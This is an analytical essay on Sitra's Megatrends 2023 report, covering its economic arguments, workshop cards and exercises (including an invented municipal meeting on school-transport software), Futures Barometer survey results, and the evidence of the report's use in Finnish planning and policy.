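Dufva and Rekola argue that inequality and damage to nature are undermining the economy. They cite the World Inequality Report 2022, which found that in 2021 the richest 10% of people received 52% of the world's income and owned 76% of its wealth, while the poorest half received 8.5% and owned 2%. (The chart mislabels the middle 40% as the "middle 50%".) In Finland the richest 10% own nearly half of all net wealth. On damage to nature, they point to the costs of floods, storms, heatwaves and drought. They acknowledge that growth has also done a great deal of good, and that extreme poverty had long been falling until the pandemic reversed the trend in 2020.

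Dufva and Rekola see a lack of vision as the main obstacle to change. Economists, business and labour market organisations and leading politicians dominate the Finnish debate, and they judge success by the usual indicators. Public finances also hold back change. Government budgets have contained more environmentally harmful spending and tax breaks than carbon-neutral ones, and both in Finland and worldwide, more of the energy-related pandemic stimulus went to fossil fuels than to clean energy. This is better evidence of an obstacle than the narrowness of the debate, because governments are funding the problem they have promised to solve.

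The hardest question in the chapter is whether an economy can grow while using less material. Total material use equals GDP multiplied by the material used per euro of GDP. If GDP grows by 2% a year and material per euro falls by 1%, total use still rises by about 1%, which is relative decoupling. If material per euro falls by 3%, total use falls by about 1%, which is absolute decoupling. Dufva and Rekola write that relative decoupling has happened, but absolute decoupling only in limited cases and too slowly for the climate goals. They conclude that the key goal is to cut consumption.

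Dufva and Rekola sort proposals for a fair and sustainable economy into two camps. One wants to change the economic system profoundly so that it no longer depends on growth. The other starts from the present system and uses market tools to make growth green. They do not openly pick a side. Their call to cut consumption fits the first camp, but on the next page they write that investment in the green transition will drive growth and create jobs in the long term, which is what the second camp believes.

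Supporters of green growth have a good reply to the claim that consumption must fall. The climate responds to emissions rather than spending, and a country can cut emissions by changing its energy sources. Finland, Sweden and the UK all emit far less than in 1990 and have much larger economies, and imports explain only part of the fall. Cutting consumption alone is also a weak tool. Global carbon dioxide emissions fell by only about 5% in 2020, when lockdowns stopped much of the world's travel and shopping. Growth also helps to pay for pensions and care while the workforce shrinks. In *Suomi 2051*, from the Finnish economic research institute Etla, Kangasharju and Rouvinen (2026) set out a vision of this kind, in which Finland permanently catches up with Nordic living standards and clean electricity is part of its competitive edge. However, their vision is a goal and does not show that total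 material use would fall.

Dufva and Rekola still have a strong point about speed. None of those three countries has come close to cutting emissions by 14% a year for eight years, as the footprint target requires. They are also right that cleaner energy does not remove the need for materials, since wind farms, power grids and batteries use a lot of metal. Their evidence supports the claim that people must use less fossil fuel and fewer new materials, but it does not show that consumption as a whole must fall, because consumption also includes services such as haircuts and concerts. The chapter would be more convincing if it made this distinction. It could also have discussed whose consumption should fall, since a chart in the chapter on nature shows that the richest 10% of the world's people cause 48% of carbon dioxide emissions and the poorest half cause 11.5%.

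The preferred future is a restorative and regenerative economy, which repairs damage as well as avoiding it. Its positive effects, or "handprint", would be larger than its footprint. It would also rebuild social capital, such as skills and trust. The idea is attractive, but the handprint is hard to measure. Carbon emissions have an agreed unit, whereas a company that counts its own positive effects can choose what to compare them with. Dufva and Rekola suggest ecosystem accounting, a way of recording the state of ecosystems and the benefits people get from them. This would be more useful to a country than to someone checking a single firm's claims.

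Little of this was new. In 2020 Dufva wrote about a regenerative economy and "re-coupling", in which a better environment becomes the aim of the economy instead of a limit on it. Lower consumption was one item in a list of changes in 2020 and the key goal by 2023. The 2023 edition also added problems that the pandemic and the war had exposed, such as fragile supply chains and dependence on imported energy. In 2026 Sitra moved the circular economy to the nature theme, which left the combined theme of economy and technology with an emphasis on productivity.

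### From fossil fuels to political strain

The energy crisis of 2022 best shows how the themes connect, although Dufva and Rekola describe it in pieces across several chapters. Europe depended on fossil fuels, many of them Russian. The invasion of Ukraine reduced the supply of energy and raised its price. Higher energy and production costs then sped up inflation, and people worried about how they would manage. This uncertainty makes many voters want simple answers, which populist parties offer. In 2026 the news outlet MTV Uutiset reported Sitra's view that the rise of populism threatens the green transition. If it does, countries will depend on fossil fuels for longer, and a similar crisis can happen again.

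The early links are solid. Few people would deny that energy prices contributed to inflation, though it had other causes, including the supply problems left by the pandemic. The link to populism is weaker. A chart in the 2020 edition, covering 1998 to 2018, shows the populist share of the vote in Europe growing long before the energy crisis, so high prices can at most have added to a trend with older causes.

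The same shock can also have the opposite effect. Joona uses relatively little fossil fuel and no artificial fertiliser, and he says the war has been less of a problem for his farm than for many others. A high heating bill will make some voters want to leave fossil fuels sooner, but those who blame the bill on climate policy will want to slow down.

The 2026 edition calls for adaptation and for a society that strengthens nature, but Sitra concedes that other crises have drawn attention away from the environmental crisis even as it accelerates. *Katsaus työelämän trendeihin* (2026), Tampere Universities' review of trends in working life, cites the Global Risks Report 2026 for a similar shift among international experts, who are now more worried about other problems than they were in earlier years.

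## Using the report in workshops and in Finnish policy

Sitra wanted people to work with Megatrends 2023 as well as read it. The report ends with exercises, and Sitra also published slides, templates, a video of the key messages and a deck of 55 cards. Each card describes one trend in a short paragraph. People could order the deck or use the cards online, and for the first time Sitra also made a version in plain Finnish.

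Sitra (2022) also wrote a guide for group discussions. It suggests asking participants which megatrends feel familiar and which they already see in their daily lives. It also advises groups to pause now and then so people can think alone, and to let them write down their ideas before they speak. This should help quieter participants.

### The cards and exercises

Dufva and Rekola offer six exercises:

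| Purpose | What the group does |
|---|---|
| Vision | Imagines the best course one megatrend could take and describes the resulting world in a sentence |
| Strategy | Picks the megatrends that matter most to the organisation and works out their good and bad effects on it |
| Wider perspective | Looks at a megatrend from another point of view, such as that of a child, a forest owner or a spruce tree |
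| Learning | Researches one megatrend, then asks how it affects their field and how they could influence it |
| Risk assessment | Checks existing plans against the megatrends |
| General futures thinking | Answers three questions based on the Futures Triangle |

The risk exercise is thin because it leaves out the questions risk assessors normally ask about how likely an event is and how much harm it would do.

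Dufva and Rekola recommend the strategy exercise because it involves no speculation, only "solidly factual information", although their own appendix and Sitra's web page *Megatrends* both describe megatrends as an interpretation. The cards also contain recommendations, such as stronger climate policy on the global warming card. A strategy group that takes everything on a card as fact may adopt Sitra's opinions without noticing. The cards give no sources, so the group has to go back to the report to check the claims.

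### An illustration: software for school transport

This workshop is invented. A Finnish municipality has to provide free school transport for pupils who live more than five kilometres from school, or whose route is too hard or dangerous for them. Two officials read every application. A supplier offers software that would decide the applications instead, and the head of education calls a two-hour meeting with one of the officials, a headteacher, the IT manager, the data protection officer and a parent.

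They start by writing down the question of whether software should decide these applications from next August. The IT manager picks the card "AI applications permeate society", and the data protection officer picks "Data collection is increasing". The parent adds "Technology creates inequality", because some families struggle with online forms. The group then discusses the triangle's three questions in order.

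**Which changes under way affect the topic?** Most parents already apply online, and a neighbouring municipality has bought similar software. The AI card raises accountability, so the group asks who would answer for a wrong refusal. On the data card, Sitra asks who owns data and who can access it. Here the supplier would hold children's addresses and any health information that parents attach.

**What prevents the municipality from moving forward?** Its digital map measures distances well but does not show which roads lack pavements or lighting. One official knows the dangerous roads from memory. The law is also a limit, because since May 2023 Finland's Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities automate only decisions that need no case-by-case judgement. The municipality can therefore automate decisions based on distance but not those that require judging danger. The law counts as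 an obstacle in the triangle, although here it protects children.

**What images of the future do people have, and what is the best that could happen?** At best, a family that lives far from school gets an immediate yes, and officials have more time for difficult cases. Dufva and Rekola do not ask for the worst outcome, so the group adds one in which a seven-year-old walks along an unlit main road because the software measured 4.8 kilometres and nobody checked anything else.

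The head of education then decides that the software may approve applications based on distance but may never refuse one. An official will decide all the others, and parents can still apply on paper. By the end of April, the IT manager will run last year's applications through the software. If it gets more than 1% of the distances wrong, the municipality will not buy it. The data protection officer will add limits on the use of the children's data to the contract.

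The cards helped the group think about accountability, data and families who cannot easily apply online. The people in the room supplied the knowledge of the law, the gaps in the map and the local roads, and a good official might have reached the same decision without the cards.

### How such sessions go wrong

One mistake is to treat a trend as a forecast. Someone might say that every municipality will use AI software by 2030, so this one has to buy it now. The AI card supports only the weaker claim that such software is becoming more common. On the instruction card of *Megatrend cards* (2023), Sitra says that the deck cannot be used to predict the future. A date or a "will" that isn't on any card is a warning sign of this mistake. The deck includes a useful exercise for avoiding it. Players imagine the opposite of a few trends and ask what would have had to happen to bring it about.

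A group might also choose only the cards it likes. If the IT manager had picked all three, the group might have discussed automation and the growth of the data economy and never thought about paper forms. If every card supports the plan, the person most sceptical of the plan should choose another card, or the group can draw one at random.

Groups can also easily confuse what is possible with what is probable. In one exercise, players create the best possible picture of the future. This becomes a problem if someone uses the hours saved in that picture to plan next year's budget, so the group should ask where each figure came from. In the example, the test on last year's applications would give the municipality a real estimate of the hours saved.

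A workshop is most likely to fail by ending without a decision. None of the eight exercises on the instruction card or the six in the report requires participants to agree who will do what by when. This is fine if the purpose is to learn. But if a municipality needs a decision, the chair should keep the last 20 minutes for making one, and should count it as made only if the group has named a responsible person and a date.

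### How Finns saw the five megatrends

Sitra surveyed public opinion of the megatrends in its Futures Barometer, which it also ran in 2019 and 2021. Sitra's *Tulevaisuusbarometri 2023* (2023) reports that the research company Kantar TNS surveyed 2,150 people aged 15 to 84 through its web panels in November 2022 and weighted the answers to match the population. Sitra gives a margin of error of 2.1 percentage points, which does not cover any bias from using a web panel. Such bias matters for questions about technology because people who avoid the internet cannot take part.

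Respondents read a short description of each megatrend without being told that it came from Sitra. Lähdemäki-Pekkinen, Rekola and colleagues (2023), in *Tulevaisuusbarometri 2023*, analysed the answers. The table adds together the people who answered "very much" and "fairly much":

| Megatrend | Matches my view | Affects my life | I can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature's carrying capacity eroding | 56% | 48% | 27% |
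| Growing well-being challenges | 60% | 48% | 19% |
| The battle for democracy intensifies | 52% | 42% | 18% |
| Competition for digital power gears up | 60% | 53% | 19% |
| Economic foundations are cracking | 57% | 44% | 16% |

Most people recognised Sitra's picture, but 26% to 31%, depending on the description, said it matched their own view only a little or not at all. Agreement was lower than in 2021, although Sitra had changed the wording. Supporters of the Greens and the Left Alliance agreed most, and supporters of the Finns Party least. Nearly 60% of Finns Party supporters largely or wholly rejected the description of nature. The most common reason people gave for rejecting it was that it exaggerated.

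Some of those who disagreed with Sitra's descriptions may have been rejecting its remedy rather than its facts. The description of nature said that Finland had a growing need for ecological reconstruction, so someone could accept that the climate is warming and still disagree with it. The description of the economy said that inequality and the environmental crisis created a need for reform. Results for small parties are also very uncertain. Lähdemäki-Pekkinen and colleagues report that 72% of Movement Now's supporters agreed with the description of democracy, but the survey included only 28 of them, so the margin of error is almost 20 points.

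The clearest finding of the same survey was that 81% said people can shape the future, yet no more than 27% thought they personally had much influence on any of the five megatrends. This was a problem for a report meant to inspire action, but the report didn't cause it, since Sitra did the survey before publishing. Young people were more confident than others and felt the changes more strongly. The chart shows that 68% of those aged 15 to 24 thought the erosion of nature affected their lives (the text gives 78%, apparently by mistake).

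Respondents also chose up to five goals for the next ten years from a list. Preserving the welfare state came first, with 45%, followed by balancing public finances, with 40%. Limiting warming to 1.5°C fell from third place in 2021 to sixth, and halting biodiversity loss fell from fourth to seventh. These goals fell mostly because Sitra had added two popular ones to the list, national security and the well-being of children. Without those additions, the environmental goals would have ranked fourth and fifth.

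### Who used the 2023 edition

The evidence that people used Megatrends 2023 varies widely in strength. Distribution figures show only that the materials reached people, and a citation shows that someone thought the report worth mentioning. Evidence that an organisation used the report in its planning is stronger, and evidence that the report changed a decision is stronger still.

In a summary of its work in 2023, Sitra says that tens of thousands of Finns used its materials to learn about megatrends, but it doesn't explain how it counted them. On the order page for *Megatrend cards 2023* (2023), it calls the cards very popular and asks people to order only the decks they need. Lähdemäki-Pekkinen and colleagues write that 1,400 groups across Finland met in January 2023, around the launch, to discuss the future. That is active use, but they don't report what any of the groups decided.

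There is less evidence from education and business. The University of Oulu blog post *Determined Finns believe in the future and build it* cites both the report and the Barometer as signs that Finns believe in the future, but it does not show that anyone taught with the report. Dufva and Rekola mention that Sitra's megatrend materials had reached companies, public bodies and schools, but they wrote this before the 2023 edition came out, so it describes earlier editions. VTT, Finland's state-owned technical research centre, did the background research for its own trend report in autumn 2023, then checked the megatrends it had identified with Sitra and two companies (VTT, 2024). VTT evidently valued Sitra's expertise, but it may not have relied on the 2023 edition.

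The best-documented use of the report in planning is in local government. *Kansallinen tilannekuva* (Nurmijärven kunta, 2023) is a background paper on municipal strategy from a project that the municipality of Nurmijärvi ran with Mäntsälä and Sipoo. It is dated February 2023, a month after Sitra's report came out, and is aimed mainly at municipal leaders and strategy specialists. The paper summarises all five of Sitra's themes, and the first of its 16 observations for leaders is that municipalities increasingly need to identify megatrends early and assess their local effects. But the summary does not connect any theme to a choice facing any of the three municipalities.

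Another of the 16 observations may help explain why: municipalities spend a lot on collecting information but make little use of it. If so, one more good overview of global change will not help them much unless someone has the job of acting on it.

### The election, the ministries and Parliament

Sitra published the Barometer on 10 March 2023, about three weeks before the parliamentary election. Lähdemäki-Pekkinen and colleagues say they wanted to bring Finns' hopes for the future into the campaign. The Chinese news agency Xinhua covered the results in *Ukraine crisis affects Finns' attitudes to future* (2023). In the survey, democratic reform and the fair use of data, which are central to two of the report's five themes, were among the issues that mattered least to people's vote. This evidence does not show that Megatrends 2023 changed the election debate or the programme that Petteri Orpo's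 government agreed in June 2023.

Finnish ministries need Sitra's report less than municipalities do, because they produce their own. The government published a report on the future in January 2023, the same month as Sitra, and the municipality of Nurmijärvi summarises the two side by side. The reports share many themes, including great-power competition, biodiversity loss and mental health. A ministry could have taken any of these themes from either report or from many other sources, so finding one in a policy paper is not evidence of Sitra's influence.

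Dufva appears in the records of Parliament's Committee for the Future (Tulevaisuusvaliokunta), but not in connection with the 2023 edition. The committee's report TuVM 1/2026, *Valtioneuvoston tulevaisuusselonteon ensimmäinen osa* (2026), examines the first part of the government's next futures report, which analyses 26 drivers of change and presents four scenarios for 2045. The committee lists Dufva and Veera Heinonen, both of Sitra, among several dozen experts it heard. Its report cites no edition of Sitra's megatrends when describing the government's analysis or the experts' views on its quality. The hearings took place in autumn 2025 and spring 2026, around the time of Sitra's 2026 edition. They show that Parliament wanted to hear from Sitra's experts, but they are not evidence that it used the 2023 edition.

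Sitra's cards do have two gaps that the experts criticized in the government's foresight, though. The experts praised the government's work but said that it gave no probabilities, which made it hard to set priorities, and did not discuss who should act in each scenario.

Evaluations of Sitra do not show whether the report influenced policy either. *Vaikuttavuusarviointi 7* (2019), Sitra's evaluation of its futures work, came out more than three years before this edition. *Kohti muutosvoimaa ja ketteryyttä* (Halme, Oosi and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the strategic position of Sitra as a whole. In Sitra's own stakeholder survey of October 2023, which drew over 850 responses, 70% thought Sitra had developed ways of working that promoted Finland's development, growth and well-being, but the question was not about the megatrends. The evidence therefore shows that the 2023 edition was used in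 municipal planning, but not that it affected any particular policy decision.
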